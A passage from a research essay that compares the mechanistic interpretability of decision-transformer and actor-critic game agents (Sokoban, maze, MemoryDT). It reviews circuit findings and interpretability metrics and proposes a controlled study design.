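Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn corners. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels behind the suppression in step 4, both routes stayed active on a level with two equally good routes. They also used the explanation to get the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4. They found the same kinds of kernel in four more networks with different random seeds.

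Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended 86.3% of the time. The paper's highest score, 99.7%, is less impressive because it comes from channels that hold the next action just before the output. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered, and 21 channels remain unexplained.

| Agent | Information located | Computation explained | Strongest use of the explanation |
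|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer decision transformer | Heads and MLP needed to avoid balls or the goal | Part of how one head stops the agent at a ball | Ablating that head makes the agent hit balls |
| MemoryDT | A direction for the instruction | No circuit found | Decoys that usually fool the agent |
| Maze agent | 11 channels that track the cheese | No full circuit found | Partly redirecting the agent |
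| Sokoban agent | 59 path channels | How paths start, grow, fail and compete | Solving a much larger board |

The account of the Sokoban agent is much more developed than the others, even though the agent's task is much harder than MemoryDT's single turn. This is strong evidence that actor-critic networks are not too opaque for this kind of work. It doesn't show that they are easier to interpret than decision transformers, because the studies differ in many other ways.

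### The residual stream

The additive residual stream was very useful for interpreting Bloom's one-layer agent, which had no layer normalisation. MemoryDT had layer normalisation and three layers, so its components could affect one another across layers, and its circuits have not been identified.

Convolutional networks can be additive in places too. The maze agent contains residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, and Mini and colleagues made their edits after one of these. But the agent has no single stream from input to output. In the Sokoban agent, the layers that process the image have no non-linearity, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply them together with the next set of weights to get a single 9-by-9 kernel that showed directly how the image affects each part of the memory.

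Convolutional networks also have an advantage that gridworld transformers lack, because their channels are laid out like the board and the same kernel applies at every square. An analyst who understands one kernel understands what it does nearly everywhere. MemoryDT, by contrast, had to learn a separate vector for a key on each square. For board-like tasks, this advantage could easily matter more for interpretability than a transformer's residual stream.

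### Tools from language models

Jucys and colleagues point out that most mechanistic interpretability research has been about language models, so transformer agents should benefit from it. But in 2024, Moodley and colleagues found fewer options for understanding decision transformers and relied on general software to extract and display attention. Existing methods can also apply to these agents without producing their usual results. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies transformers that control robots, warns researchers not to assume that features in such models are perfectly separated.

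The maze and Sokoban results rely mostly on the same methods: linear probes, ablation, swapping activations between runs and adding vectors to them. Only the analysis of attention heads needs a transformer. Recurrent networks also have an older line of interpretability research. Barez and colleagues cite work from the 1990s that sorted a recurrent network's memory into a few distinct states and described its decisions as rules for moving between them.

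Researchers have more software and experience for analyzing decision transformers than for analyzing actor-critic networks. This makes the work quicker to begin, but doesn't imply that decision transformers are simpler.

### The return token as a contrast

Bloom compared varying the requested return to flashing lights on and off from a distance to draw attention to circuits. This is an advantage over the maze agent, which has no input that changes its behaviour while the board stays the same.

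But researchers studying actor-critic agents easily found other contrasts. They moved the cheese, built levels with two routes, or gave the agent extra time. In MemoryDT, too, the contrast that worked best was between a key and a ball as the instruction, and it could be used with any agent trained on that task. Bloom tried to trace the return through MemoryDT but got a result nobody has explained. In some larger decision transformers, the requested return hardly changes the behaviour, so there is even less of an effect to trace.

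### The missing critic

To explain an actor-critic network's action, an analyst can follow the actor's output and ignore the critic's. The critic could still complicate the analysis, because the two usually share most of their layers, and some activations in those layers may exist only to estimate reward. Perhaps some of the Sokoban agent's 21 unexplained channels serve this purpose, but no one has checked.

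A critic can also help. Hilton and colleagues used the one in their CoinRun agent to see which objects the network treated as good or bad. In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic mostly counts the active squares in the path channels. That would be a sensible shortcut, since each step in a plan reduces the return. If the critic does work this way, explaining it takes little extra work once the plan is understood.

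A decision transformer may still compute something about future reward even though it has no critic, because its ideal output depends on which returns tend to follow each action. To test whether a critic makes an agent harder to interpret, researchers could train the return-predicting variant from Chen and colleagues alongside a standard decision transformer and compare how hard their actions are to trace.

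### What else differs between the studies

"Decision transformer" and "actor-critic network" each combine an architecture with a training method, but these can be chosen separately. For example, Tan and colleagues trained a transformer to play the Game of Hidden Rules, first by having it copy a script and then by having it learn from reward. They applied their sparse autoencoder only to the final network. Applying it to the network before reward training as well would show what that training changed, since the architecture and task would be the same.

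| | Trained by imitation | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | MemoryDT | Hidden Rules agent (after copying a script) |
| Convolutional and recurrent | No comparable study found | Sokoban agent |

Each of these agents has a different task, so no two cells can be compared directly.

Some evidence suggests that the training signal itself matters. *pico-WAM* (2026) tests a compact model that both chooses actions and predicts their consequences. When its encoder learned only from copying behaviour, and not from prediction, the model scored 44.3 percentage points lower with search on the paper's measure, while the effect on acting without search was inconclusive. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studies models that solve Rubik's Cubes. Explicitly training them to model the cube first made probes more accurate and edits more effective. Both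 results suggest that copying actions alone may produce less useful internal representations, which would count against sequence-model agents. However, neither paper compares imitation with actor-critic training.

The tasks also differ in variety. The Sokoban agent in the 2024 study was trained on 900,000 levels and the maze agent on 100,000, while MemoryDT's task has four layouts. If Hilton and colleagues are right that varied training data produces interpretable features, the difference in variety could by itself explain much of the gap.

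Size probably explains less. The Sokoban agent has 1.29 million parameters, about as many as MemoryDT, and the maze agent has 3.5 million. Only Bloom's one-layer agent is much smaller.

Research effort may explain much of the difference. The Sokoban results took three papers that studied the same architecture with similar probes. MemoryDT had only two write-ups, mostly by one person, and a few more studies might have found the circuit.

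### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, scored several kinds of small control network on the same tasks. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the robot's state. Each path through a tree then stands for a strategy, such as "leaning forward and falling fast". They computed three scores:

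- **Variance:** how much a neuron's activity varies within one strategy (lower is better).
- **Mutual information gap:** how much better the best neuron for a strategy identifies it than the next best does.
- **Modularity:** how far each neuron keeps to a single strategy.

Which architecture ranks best depends on the metric. On simple control tasks, an LSTM (a recurrent network) had the lowest variance, but its mutual information gap was 0.23, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary feed-forward network. A decision transformer, reported in an appendix, did very well on variance and modularity but slightly below average on the mutual information gap.

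The decision transformer did well on variance and modularity, the two scores that had little to do with explanation quality, and a little worse than average on the mutual information gap, which was more closely related to it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues checked how well each score agreed with measures of the quality of the resulting explanations, such as how short they were. The mutual information gap had rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.51 with these measures, while the correlations for variance and modularity ranged from −0.15 to 0.16. All of these scores describe single neurons, so they don't measure how hard it would be to find a circuit.

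### A controlled comparison

No one appears to have compared the circuits of the two kinds of agent. A fair test would fill all four cells of the table above on a single task. Sokoban would suit it well, because analysts could check their methods against the existing account of the DRC.

The researchers would train transformers and convolutional recurrent networks of similar size, some of each by imitation and the others by reward. Five random seeds for each of the four combinations would give 20 networks. All of them should receive the board in the same form. The recordings for imitation should come from a conventional puzzle solver, since recordings from a trained DRC, which is a convolutional recurrent network, might favour networks of that type.

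The comparison should use saved versions of the networks that solve about the same share of levels at each difficulty. Otherwise, a network might seem simple only because it plays badly. Networks with equal scores can still differ internally. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) found agents that earned high rewards on simple control tasks even though their internal predictions were inaccurate just a few steps ahead.

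Comparing circuits by their number of weights would be fairer than counting components, because components differ in size between architectures. In a 256-dimensional transformer with eight heads, each head handles 32 numbers per token, while a convolutional channel holds one number per square. For each network, the analyst should look for the smallest circuit that preserves, say, 90% of the behaviour when they replace everything outside it. They should use the same search method and the same kind of replacement for every network, and measure the results over whole levels.

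**Prediction of new behaviour.** Before running a network on an unfamiliar kind of board, the analysts would write down what they expect it to do. Their predictions have to beat those of someone who has only watched the agent play, and such a person can already do better than a constant guess. For the maze agent, Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether it would reach the cheese, without looking inside the network. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

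Each network should get the same number of hours of analysis, from analysts who rotate between architectures and don't know how each network was trained. Several people should study each one, since judgements of interpretability can differ widely.

If transformers were easier to interpret under both kinds of training, the likely reason would be the architecture, and if networks trained by imitation were easier to interpret in both architectures, it would be the training. Giving some of the imitation-trained transformers a return token would also show how much that contrast helps, and giving some an extra output that predicts returns would show how much a critic hinders interpretation.

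In 2023, Bloom proposed a smaller comparison between MemoryDT and the PPO agent whose episodes it had learned from. This would be an easy place to start because the task is the same and the networks are small. MemoryDT learned from recordings of the PPO agent's behaviour, so shared habits would be unsurprising, but a shared circuit would be more interesting because the recordings contain nothing about the agent's internal workings. Separating the effects of architecture and training would also require either a transformer trained on the Memory task by reward or a copy of the PPO agent's network trained on the same recordings.
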